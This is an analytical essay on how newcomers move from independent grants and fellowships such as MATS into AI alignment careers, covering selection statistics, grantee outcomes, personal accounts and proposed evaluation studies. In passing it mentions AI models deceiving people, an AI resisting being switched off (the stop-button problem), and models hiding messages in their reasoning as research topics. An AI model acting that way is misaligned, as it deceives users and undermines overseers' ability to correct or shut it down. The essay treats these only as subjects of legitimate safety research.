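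Bailey credits the early advice and the tutoring, which he thought cost little compared with replacing his salary. He says that learning about transformers helped a lot with his MATS application, and that the discussions improved his judgement of research agendas. His engineering experience probably mattered too. At least three others in his group were doctoral students at top-20 universities, and he thought his place showed that industry experience also counted.

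MATS invited him to Berkeley for two months of full-time research in a group led by Owain Evans. MATS had already paid him a stipend for some of the weeks his grant covered, so he planned to make up the time with six to eight weeks of extra study afterwards, or return the money if a better opportunity came first.

His account, from early 2023, ends before the research in Berkeley began, so it shows how a grant can lead to a programme but not how the programme led to a job. He hoped to become a research engineer at an alignment organisation or on DeepMind's safety team, with another grant for independent research as his second choice.

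### Working with a future employer

A newcomer can also get hired by someone they have already worked with. The collaboration might start with a correction to an open-source tool or a comment on a paper, then lead to a joint experiment. By the time a job opens, the employer has seen how the newcomer handles a failed result or an unclear instruction, which even a good paper may not show.

Kidd's own career is an example. He was one of about five people in the first, invitation-only version of MATS, and joined its staff immediately afterwards, though to run the programme rather than to do research. Altair's preference for people he knows would have a similar effect on a research team.

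This favours people who live near other researchers or have friends in the field. An outsider can compensate by choosing projects that bring them into contact with possible employers. If Lena extends another researcher's published experiment, that researcher has a reason to read her work, and a joint follow-up would let them see how she works. A separate project might show more originality but leave her without anyone who could vouch for it.

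### Founding an organisation

Some independent researchers have an agenda that needs more people than one grant can support, so they find a co-founder, raise money for a first project and hire others to work on it. Hobbhahn took part in MATS and now leads Apollo Research, which is known for testing whether AI models deceive people. MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme.

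Kidd thinks starting an organisation suits people he calls connectors, who turn theoretical arguments about AI safety into new kinds of experiment. He says almost nobody advertises jobs for them. An organisation usually begins with one connector and then hires people he calls iterators, who run and improve experiments within an existing agenda. Someone who wants to set a new direction may therefore find it easier to start an organisation than to join one.

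That could change as AI agents take over more of the experimental work. Most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. Kidd predicted in January 2026 that managers would soon be most in demand. MATS has not formally checked how accurate its 2024 report on hiring needs was, so neither forecast is a sound basis for a newcomer's choice of career.

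Money for new organisations is easier to find than it used to be. Kidd counts about a dozen venture capital firms that focus on AI safety and several incubators, and the Transformative AI Fund wants to make first grants to new projects. But a founder has to recruit staff, manage them and raise money, and people who chose independent work so they could spend all day on research may dislike all three.

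### Staying independent

Other researchers want to stay independent. They use the results of a first grant to get a second, then look for longer-term funding or a nonprofit that can handle the administration. Wentworth has worked this way since 2019, while Byrnes has much the same freedom with the security of a salaried position.

People who can't get past short grants have a harder time. In a 2024 survey by MATS, one former participant had been applying for AI safety jobs for years, but constraints ruled out many of the jobs. This person had tried living on short grants and found it too stressful. Another former participant had about ten ideas to pursue alone and planned to start with quick ones that connected with other people's work, so that the results wouldn't get a few votes on LessWrong and then be forgotten.

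### Getting into MATS

Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Kidd says they grew by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year, or about three- to fivefold over three years. The two figures may start from different years or count applications differently. Both are higher than Kidd's figure for the growth of the AI safety field, about 25 percent a year. If applications grew by half each year and jobs by a quarter, there would be 73 percent more applicants per job after three years.

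MATS accepted a third of applicants in the summer of 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3 percent in the summer of 2025. The most detailed figures are for summer 2026, in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
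| Got at least one invitation to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The biggest cut came before any mentor saw the applications. A language model graded each person's materials, and for experimental research MATS combined the grades as follows:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

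Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical grade, software engineering 30 percent and mathematics 20 percent. Mathematics therefore counted for only 7 percent of the total score, so six months of mathematics textbooks would have done little for an applicant to this track. MATS also reduced the research grade by 15 or 40 percent if an applicant's experience was less relevant to the projects they wanted. A small project on a relevant subject can therefore make up for a weaker record. Suppose Lena gets 3 for research on lie detection and a physicist gets 4 for research in an unrelated field. After a 40 percent reduction, the physicist's grade falls to 2.4, below Lena's.

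Collecting courses and fellowships helps much less. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that people who listed more kinds of AI safety activity were barely more likely to appear on a mentor's list. It suggested asking applicants in later rounds what they had built, published or contributed.

A question that asked applicants to rank the risks from AI was a better predictor. Of the fifth of applicants whose rankings were closest to MATS's own, 15.1 percent appeared on a mentor's list, compared with 3.8 percent of the fifth whose rankings were furthest from it. Successful applicants may have understood the subject better. But a thoughtful person who disagrees with MATS about the main risks would also score low, and independent researchers are more likely than most to have unusual views.

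MATS (2026) analysed several rounds and found that a person's publication record was the most consistent predictor of how mentors later rated their work. References from AI safety organisations were more closely linked to selection than other references. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did afterwards.

Even combined, the information in applications explained only 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the round. Those ratings exist only for people MATS accepted, so the process may be better at telling strong applicants from weak ones across the whole pool. Still, for someone close to the cutoff, a rejection is weak evidence of how well they would have done.

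### Where people go after MATS

MATS says about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10 percent have co-founded a startup in the field. Elsewhere, it limits both figures to people who finished before 2025. Kidd described the 80 percent as having permanent jobs but then explained that some were independent researchers on grants, so the share with an employer must be lower.

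The 2024 survey reached 72 people from the first four programmes, or 46 percent of those alumni. Of those 72, 49 percent were working or interning in alignment and 29 percent were doing independent research. Just over half had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64 percent of those who gave details had accepted an offer.

MATS also followed people who had stayed for a four-month extension in 2024. To get in, they had to find their own funding, usually from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. Five months after the extension ended, 18 of the 36 answered questions about their work. Of those 18, a third were working independently, 22 percent were doing doctorates and 17 percent had no job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One person joined such a company in a technical role unrelated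 to safety.

These are small groups, and the job market has grown since. Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that the nonprofit FAR AI was doubling. MATS also now pays for its 6-to-12-month extension, which accepts about three-quarters of participants, so fewer people need a grant as soon as the main programme ends.

Alumni who do become independent after MATS are in a different position from people starting alone, because many have met a research collaborator through the programme (63 percent in the 2024 survey). One independent researcher called the work "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said these connections had helped enormously. When MATS later surveyed 123 alumni about how the programme had helped them, the most common answers were better skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's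 reference (21). Successful alumni were probably more likely to reply, but the answers match what employers say they want.

### Is independent work now mainly preparation?

For newcomers who want to run experiments, independent work is mostly a way into a programme, which supplies the supervision and references they couldn't get alone. Kidd advises applicants to build independent projects and join smaller programmes first. Nanda's selection task is a short independent project, so applicants have something they can publish even if he turns them down.

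People don't always move from independent research to a programme to a job. Many MATS alumni became independent researchers after the programme. Among about 650 participants and alumni of MATS and similar fellowships, 11 percent went on to do another fellowship. Some of them may have wanted to learn a new subject, and others may not have found a job after the first one.

Programmes are also a poor substitute for independent work if someone wants to develop a new way of thinking about alignment. One person with no technical background looked for a MATS mentor who would let them think, write and face criticism until they had an idea worth pursuing, but most mentors seemed to want help testing a specific hypothesis. A mentor said that even when mentors want people to think carefully for three months, a finished project does more for the participants' careers.

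This is part of a wider argument about whom MATS selects. A critic on LessWrong claimed that the typical participant had become weaker over several rounds, and that half couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Someone from MATS disagreed, citing rising coding scores and mentor ratings as evidence of greater technical ability. The 2026 analysis gives that reply little support. Average mentor ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds, and the coding scores didn't predict performance. This doesn't prove the critic right either, since mentors may have become harder to impress, and many care more about experimental skill than strategy.

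### What rejected applicants can do

MATS rejects most of its applicants. When it accepted about 15 percent, Kidd wrote in a comment that many of those rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find anything better, and that independent research was worse for them than MATS would have been. He was defending his programme, but employers rely on references, which gives some reason to believe him.

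People who reapply to MATS do better than first-time applicants. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Mentors put 15.2 percent of these returning applicants on a ranked list, compared with 6.2 percent of first-time applicants. Among those who reached the mentors' review for experimental research, the rates were closer, at 25.9 and 14.6 percent.

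A year of independent work may have made some of these people stronger. Others may just have learned how to fill in the application form, and people who came close the first time are probably more likely to return. The figures don't show how much each explanation contributes, because MATS didn't record when each person applied before or how far they got.

If MATS rejected Lena, she could apply to SPAR, which accepted about 300 people in one recent round. She could also spend the next few months extending her probe with the researcher who commented on her mini-project. Either would give her a second piece of research and someone who could describe how she works. Another six months of working alone might produce an equally good paper, but the people reading her next application still wouldn't know her.

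## How often the route succeeds

Nobody can give a reliable figure for how many people who start like Lena end up doing alignment research for a living. The LTFF made more than 820 grants but never reported how its grantees as a whole had turned out. The available evidence consists of two quick checks on small groups of grantees, an argument about grants that seemed to have produced nothing, and people's own accounts.

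### What became of the early grantees

For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere looked up the people and projects that the fund had chosen in November 2018 and April 2019. All of them had had at least two years to produce something. He deliberately kept the evaluation quick, searching Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each one and contacting very few people. He rated 23 grants on whether the project had done what the fund hoped for, or something about as valuable.

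| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a possible conflict of interest.

Eleven of the 23 grants (48 percent) did at least as well as expected. Among the 17 that Sempere could find enough information about, the rate is 65 percent. In his summary, he gives a lower rate of 30 to 40 percent and doesn't explain how he got it. Two other ways of counting come close to the top of his range. The successful grants received 41 percent of the money, and they make up 39 percent of all 28 grants, including the five he left out.

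The success rate depends mostly on how the six grants Sempere knew little about are counted. He at first assumed that silence meant failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that a few people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Counting all six as failures therefore understates the success rate, while leaving them out probably overstates it, since people with good results have more reason to publicise them. If all six had succeeded, the rate would be 74 percent. The sample is also very small. If the 17 clear cases are treated as a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval around their 65 percent success rate runs from about 41 to 83 percent.

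Some of these grants were not for alignment research. Sempere published only two of his individual ratings, and neither is for a researcher. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about alignment, and his average audience per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected, though he didn't know whether the videos led anyone to become a researcher or a donor. Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow, which later supported itself. Without these two grants, the rates fall to 43 percent of all rated grants and 60 percent of those with enough information. Other grants in the sample may not have been for research either.

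In the discussion that followed, Sempere said that individuals doing research had mostly done visibly well, and that the others seemed to have had vaguer plans. He added that he might be calling their plans vague because he knew they had failed. Only one of the grants was for upskilling, so the review is almost no help in judging how people who want a grant to study would do.

Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did much better than the others, which supports the usual advice about the order in which to do things. Sempere took this to mean that people often pursue something for free, show that they can do it, and get paid for it later.

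Sempere found the overall result a little disappointing, but one of his readers thought it was so positive that the fund must be taking too few risks. Another pointed out that the ratings compare each project only with what people expected of it. One grant could account for 99 percent of the total benefit, and it could be one that Sempere rated as disappointing. A donor to a hits-based fund should therefore care more about the size of the best results than about the success rate. Lena has more reason to care about the success rate, but she needs the rate for people like her.

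### Eighteen people at the start of their careers

Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, got a higher figure in autumn 2025. In an Effective Altruism Forum comment (in *All of calebp's Comments + Replies*), Parikh describes looking up about 18 recipients of early-career grants. At least 14 were doing work that Parikh considered clearly relevant to AI safety, effective altruism or global catastrophic risks. Parikh couldn't quickly tell what the other four were doing, and spent at most about 20 minutes on the whole check.

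Fourteen out of 18 is 78 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 55 to 91 percent if the 18 were a random sample of such grantees. Parikh didn't explain how these 18 got on the list. If they were the people who came to mind first, the real share is probably lower, because a grantmaker is more likely to remember people who stayed in touch.

Relevant work is also a loose criterion. Someone who organises conferences or lives on another study grant could meet it without doing any research, and it doesn't measure the quality of the work. Some of the 14 might have ended up doing relevant work without the LTFF, so each additional person probably cost more than a simple count suggests.

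Parikh mentioned the 18 in a discussion of "bycatch", meaning people a movement attracts but has little use for. Parikh expected LTFF grantees to be especially likely to end up that way and found it mildly reassuring that most hadn't. Someone replied that grantees should be the least likely to, because they are the most persistent and accomplished applicants. The reply is convincing, because the people most at risk are those the fund rejected, and none of them were among the 18.

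### Grants with nothing to show

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum did a similar search in 2024 and was much less impressed. The main example was a $100,000 grant in July 2022 to a company called Lone Pine Games to make and market a video game about the stop button problem (how to build an AI that won't try to stop people from switching it off). Almost two years later, the critic could find no sign of the game. The critic chose this example because it involved a company rather than an individual, but claimed to have found many other cases, some of them worse. These included independent researchers whose projects had led to no published papers.

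The manager who evaluated the grant agreed that it looked bad in retrospect and probably wouldn't make it again. But money was unusually plentiful in mid-2022, and the manager said most new ventures of this kind produce nothing. At market rates, $100,000 would pay a competent software engineer for only about two to five months.

Another representative of the fund believed that the developer had worked the promised hours. The fund asked grantees for a progress report every six months but had not tied this grant to intermediate results. It was also reluctant to reclaim money for poor progress unless both sides had agreed beforehand what good progress would be. Setting such conditions could easily double the time it took to evaluate an application.

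The critic was right that donors couldn't tell from public information whether the grants had worked. But a lack of published papers is weak evidence of failure in a field where so much research appears on LessWrong, and the fund didn't expect any research from people on upskilling grants. Outsiders also can't look up unnamed grantees. According to Zhang and colleagues, the fund accepted 159 applications between May 2023 and March 2024, and 25 grantees asked to be anonymous in its public report while 13 asked to be left out altogether.

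The fund's own progress reports would be better evidence, and its representative offered to check the critic's cases against them. The fund also agreed that it should publish more evaluations of past grants. When asked earlier what share of people with upskilling grants were doing useful work in the field several years later, it said that informal internal checks looked encouraging and that it hoped to have figures to share within a few months. By the time of the 2024 criticism, it had commissioned some evaluation work but was unhappy with the results and was looking for a better approach.

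The organization didn't explain why the evaluation had disappointed it. The evaluators might have used a poor method or been unable to get enough information. Either way, donors and applicants would know more now if the organization had published the work with a list of its faults.

No later evaluation of the grantees seems to have appeared. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, published when the fund shut in August 2026, included no figures on how they had done. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* recommended the LTFF to donors, but the researchers looked at how the fund chose its grants, not at what the recipients went on to do. They spent about ten working days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. The quarterly reports that EA Funds has promised for the LTFF's successor will help applicants, but they will list new grants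 rather than follow up on old ones.

### Moehn's four years

R. Moehn finished a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2014, with very good grades, and later spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher. He describes those years in *I'm leaving AI alignment*, published in March 2020.

He began in April 2016 as a research student at Kagoshima University, where he experimented with interrupting programs that learn by trial and error. He spent much of that year trying to get a job or internship at an alignment organisation. In 2017 he took part-time work to support himself and started programming a planning algorithm, hoping it would persuade the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative to hire him. In 2018 he applied to Ought, another organisation in the field. Ought didn't hire him, but he improved some of its software.

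The alignment researcher Paul Christiano then funded Moehn for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Moehn had settled on $5,000 a month, from which he had to pay his own social insurance. He left his job and wrote a program based on one of Christiano's ideas, in which a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to copies of themselves. He then read widely, wrote up 23 possible research projects and chose one, on what happens when the person overseeing an AI's training makes mistakes. Before he could run the experiments, he had to study the basics of machine learning for the third time.

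His results weren't good enough to persuade Christiano to continue. The LTFF and another fund also rejected him. AI Safety Camp accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to live on during the camp, which ran from March to May. For family reasons he didn't want to move to a city where alignment researchers worked, and he knew of no organisation that would employ him remotely. So he decided to look for software work, which he enjoyed more than research. He always knew whether a program worked, but he was full of doubt about whether his research was useful.

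Moehn blamed only himself and said everyone had treated him well. He thought he knew more than most young alignment researchers about software, writing and working professionally, but less about mathematics, machine learning and how to do research, which seemed to matter more. He lived so far away that he hadn't got to know the people who could have vouched for him. He also admitted to dawdling, which he got under control only at the beginning of 2020.

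Two weeks after publishing the post, he added that his biggest strategic mistake was probably aiming for results and a job from the beginning. He thought that if he had spent 2016 to 2018 learning machine learning, he would have produced results much faster once he was funded. In December 2020 he partly changed his mind. He now thought that starting with projects might have been fine if he had stayed in one area, so that each project built on the last. He also wondered whether he should have chosen programming languages, which already interested him, over machine learning, which had seemed more relevant to alignment.

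These explanations are plausible, but money also mattered. When he gave up, he had a place on a supervised team and a project that its organisers liked. At his usual rate, the three months would have cost $15,000. Nobody can say whether those months would have led to a career or only delayed his decision to give up.

He didn't leave the field completely, either. From October 2020 he coordinated applications for a later AI Safety Camp, and he has since written on LessWrong for Ashgro, which handles accounting, grants and staff administration for AI safety projects. He would therefore count as doing relevant work by Parikh's test, even though the LTFF had turned him down. The fund might have counted him as a success if it had accepted him.

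### An engineer who planned on six months

Another account comes from a senior software developer who had considered AI safety in 2018 but doubted that it suited him. At the start of 2022 he decided to try it. He gave himself about six months to switch and aimed to get a research engineering job at an AI lab that year.

Open Philanthropy supported him, and he completed a machine-learning safety bootcamp that paid a stipend. But he still had no stable income and didn't know whether he was suited to the work. Russia invaded Ukraine that February and later began to mobilise soldiers. He emigrated in the summer while trying to learn a new field. His English wasn't good enough for the amount of reading, which he thought required skimming 200 to 300 words a minute. He now thinks he spent too long on the theory of AI safety when he was clearly better suited to engineering.

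In 2023 he joined an AI Safety Camp team and put 453 hours into one risky project over 10 to 12 months. The team got a paper into a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He still regards the extra months as a mistake and thinks the team should have published when the camp ended, because its results did not improve after that.

The UK's AI Security Institute was offering bounties for tests of AI models, and he wrote two applications in a few hours each. It accepted both. He built one test in about three weeks and received a bounty, while the other project was postponed. He valued this outcome more than his time in MATS or the ARENA programme, both of which took far longer. By then he was also specialising in how models might hide messages in their written reasoning, which he considers another fortunate choice.

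He draws four pieces of advice from all this:

1. Find a structured programme and work hard to be one of the best people in it.
2. Begin with projects of one to two months that senior researchers or the community think are worthwhile. Projects of six months or more can wait.
3. Find a specialty.
4. Spend about 60 percent of the time on theory and 40 percent on practice, instead of 90 and 10.

He recommends that people working alone take small questions from the "future work" sections of recent papers, because a large team at Google or OpenAI may publish something similar within weeks.

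He argues for short projects because a few people in the field get almost all the rewards, so it makes sense to try many things quickly. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each short project has a 10 percent chance of getting noticed, independently of the others, five of them have a 41 percent chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). A single long project that took the same total time would need a 41 percent chance to match that. But he treats one bounty as proof that this works, and one success isn't enough to prove it. Someone who made ten quick attempts and won nothing would have drawn the opposite conclusion. His first piece of advice also doesn't quite match his own experience, since he got more from the bounty than from the programmes, although they may have taught him some of what he needed to win it.

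The engineer and Moehn had different regrets about studying, seemingly because they started with different skills. Moehn lacked the machine-learning skills that his experiments required and wished he had studied more before starting projects. The engineer already had years of technical experience and wished he had done less of his general reading about AI safety. They largely agree about choosing projects, as both regretted spreading their effort or committing too much of it before they knew what would work. The engineer doesn't report ever getting the lab job he had planned on, so even his more cheerful account is hard to classify as a success or a failure.

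### The people nobody counts

Accounts like these come from a small and unusual group. People whose research went well have good reason to write about it, because the post may help them get their next grant or job. Accounts of failure can attract readers too, and Moehn's is his most popular post on LessWrong, but he was already used to writing in public and still felt friendly towards the field. Someone who studied alone for three months, posted nothing and returned to their old job leaves no public account for a reviewer to find.

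Reviewers also have good reason to keep failures private. Sempere withheld most of his ratings because he thought publishing them might make grantees who had produced nothing feel worse and lead other people to treat them badly. His judgements were also speculative, and a wrong one could do harm. The LTFF's managers were too busy in the early years to follow up on everyone. One manager expected to look closely at an old grant when the same person applied again, which would miss people who had quit.

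Rejected applicants far outnumber grantees, and neither Sempere nor Parikh looked at them. In 2020 the LTFF made 34 grants from 211 applications. Suppose each application came from a different person, and 65 percent of grantees and 10 percent of rejected applicants succeeded. Then about 22 grantees and 18 rejected applicants would have succeeded, which is 40 people out of 211, or 19 percent. The 19 percent figure is the relevant one for Lena before she applies. It is still too high for the whole route, because many people give up before they apply for anything.

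The largest gap is the lack of a comparison group. Funders try to choose people who are likely to do well, so their grantees should do better than other people even if the money makes no difference. The same problem affects the figures for MATS alumni and stories like Bailey's.

The older evidence may also not apply to people starting now. Sempere's commenters told him in 2021 that the LTFF had changed a lot since 2018. It has since closed, and newcomers today apply to different funders and can use AI agents to write most of the code.

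### How to find out

Lena's question and a funder's question need different studies. To estimate her chances, researchers would have to enroll people at the start, perhaps when they begin an introductory course or first apply for a small grant, and follow all of them for about five years. If 20 percent of 500 participants ended up in alignment research, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points. Those who left would be the hardest to reach, so the researchers should offer payment for replies and search public records for anyone who doesn't respond. They could publish only totals, which would avoid the harm to individuals that worried Sempere.

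A funder wants to know how much difference a grant makes, and for this the LTFF's old applications might be useful. The fund required an average score of 2.0 before November 2022 and 2.5 afterwards, so an applicant who scored 2.3 would have received money in October but not in December. Researchers could compare the two groups some years later. But FTX had just collapsed, and life may have become harder for everyone in the field. To allow for that, they would also look at applicants who scored above 2.5 and could get funding in both periods. With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

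| Average score | Applied before the change | Applied after the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 2.5 | Funded; 60% now do alignment research | Rejected; 40% do | −20 points |
| Above 2.5 | Funded; 75% do | Funded; 65% do | −10 points |

The second row suggests that 10 of the 20 points in the first row came from the harder times, and the other 10 would be the effect of the grant. This estimate is valid only if the harder times hurt both groups equally and managers kept scoring in the same way. The researchers would also have to analyze the grants the fund put on hold in 2023 separately, since a late grant may do less good than a prompt one.

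There may also be too few cases. Even a simple comparison needs about 90 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 30 to 50 percent. The LTFF made about 200 grants in the first ten months of 2022 if it worked at an even pace. By Bergal and colleagues' estimate, the higher threshold would have ruled out 28 percent of them, or fewer than 60, and not all of those were for alignment. The comparison would probably detect a very large effect of grants but could easily miss a moderate one. The applications still exist, and the fund copied almost all of them into Lightcone Commons where it had permission, but applicants would probably have to agree to their use in this comparison.

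A lottery would give a clearer answer. Suppose a funder has 180 applicants close to its threshold and money for half of them. It could draw 90 names at random and give each person $40,000. The grants would cost $3.6 million, which the funder would have spent on this group anyway. Managers might dislike leaving the choice to chance, but their scores are a poor guide to which of two borderline applicants is better. Strong applicants would still get grants in the usual way.

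After one, three and five years, the funder would ask everyone, including those who lost the draw, what work they were doing and who paid for it. Experienced researchers would rate samples of that work without knowing who had won. The funder should decide beforehand whether a job like Moehn's at Ashgro counts as a success, or it could later choose the definition that made its grants look best. One commenter on the 2024 criticism suggested spending 2 percent of grant money on outside evaluation. For the LTFF, that would have been about $700,000 over its lifetime, probably enough for a study like this.

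Even the lottery would provide little evidence about exceptional people. If one grantee in 50 did work valuable enough to justify all the other grants, there would be a 16 percent chance that the 90 winners would include no such person (0.98⁹⁰ ≈ 0.16). To measure how often grantees do such work, several funders would have to pool their results and follow people for perhaps ten years.
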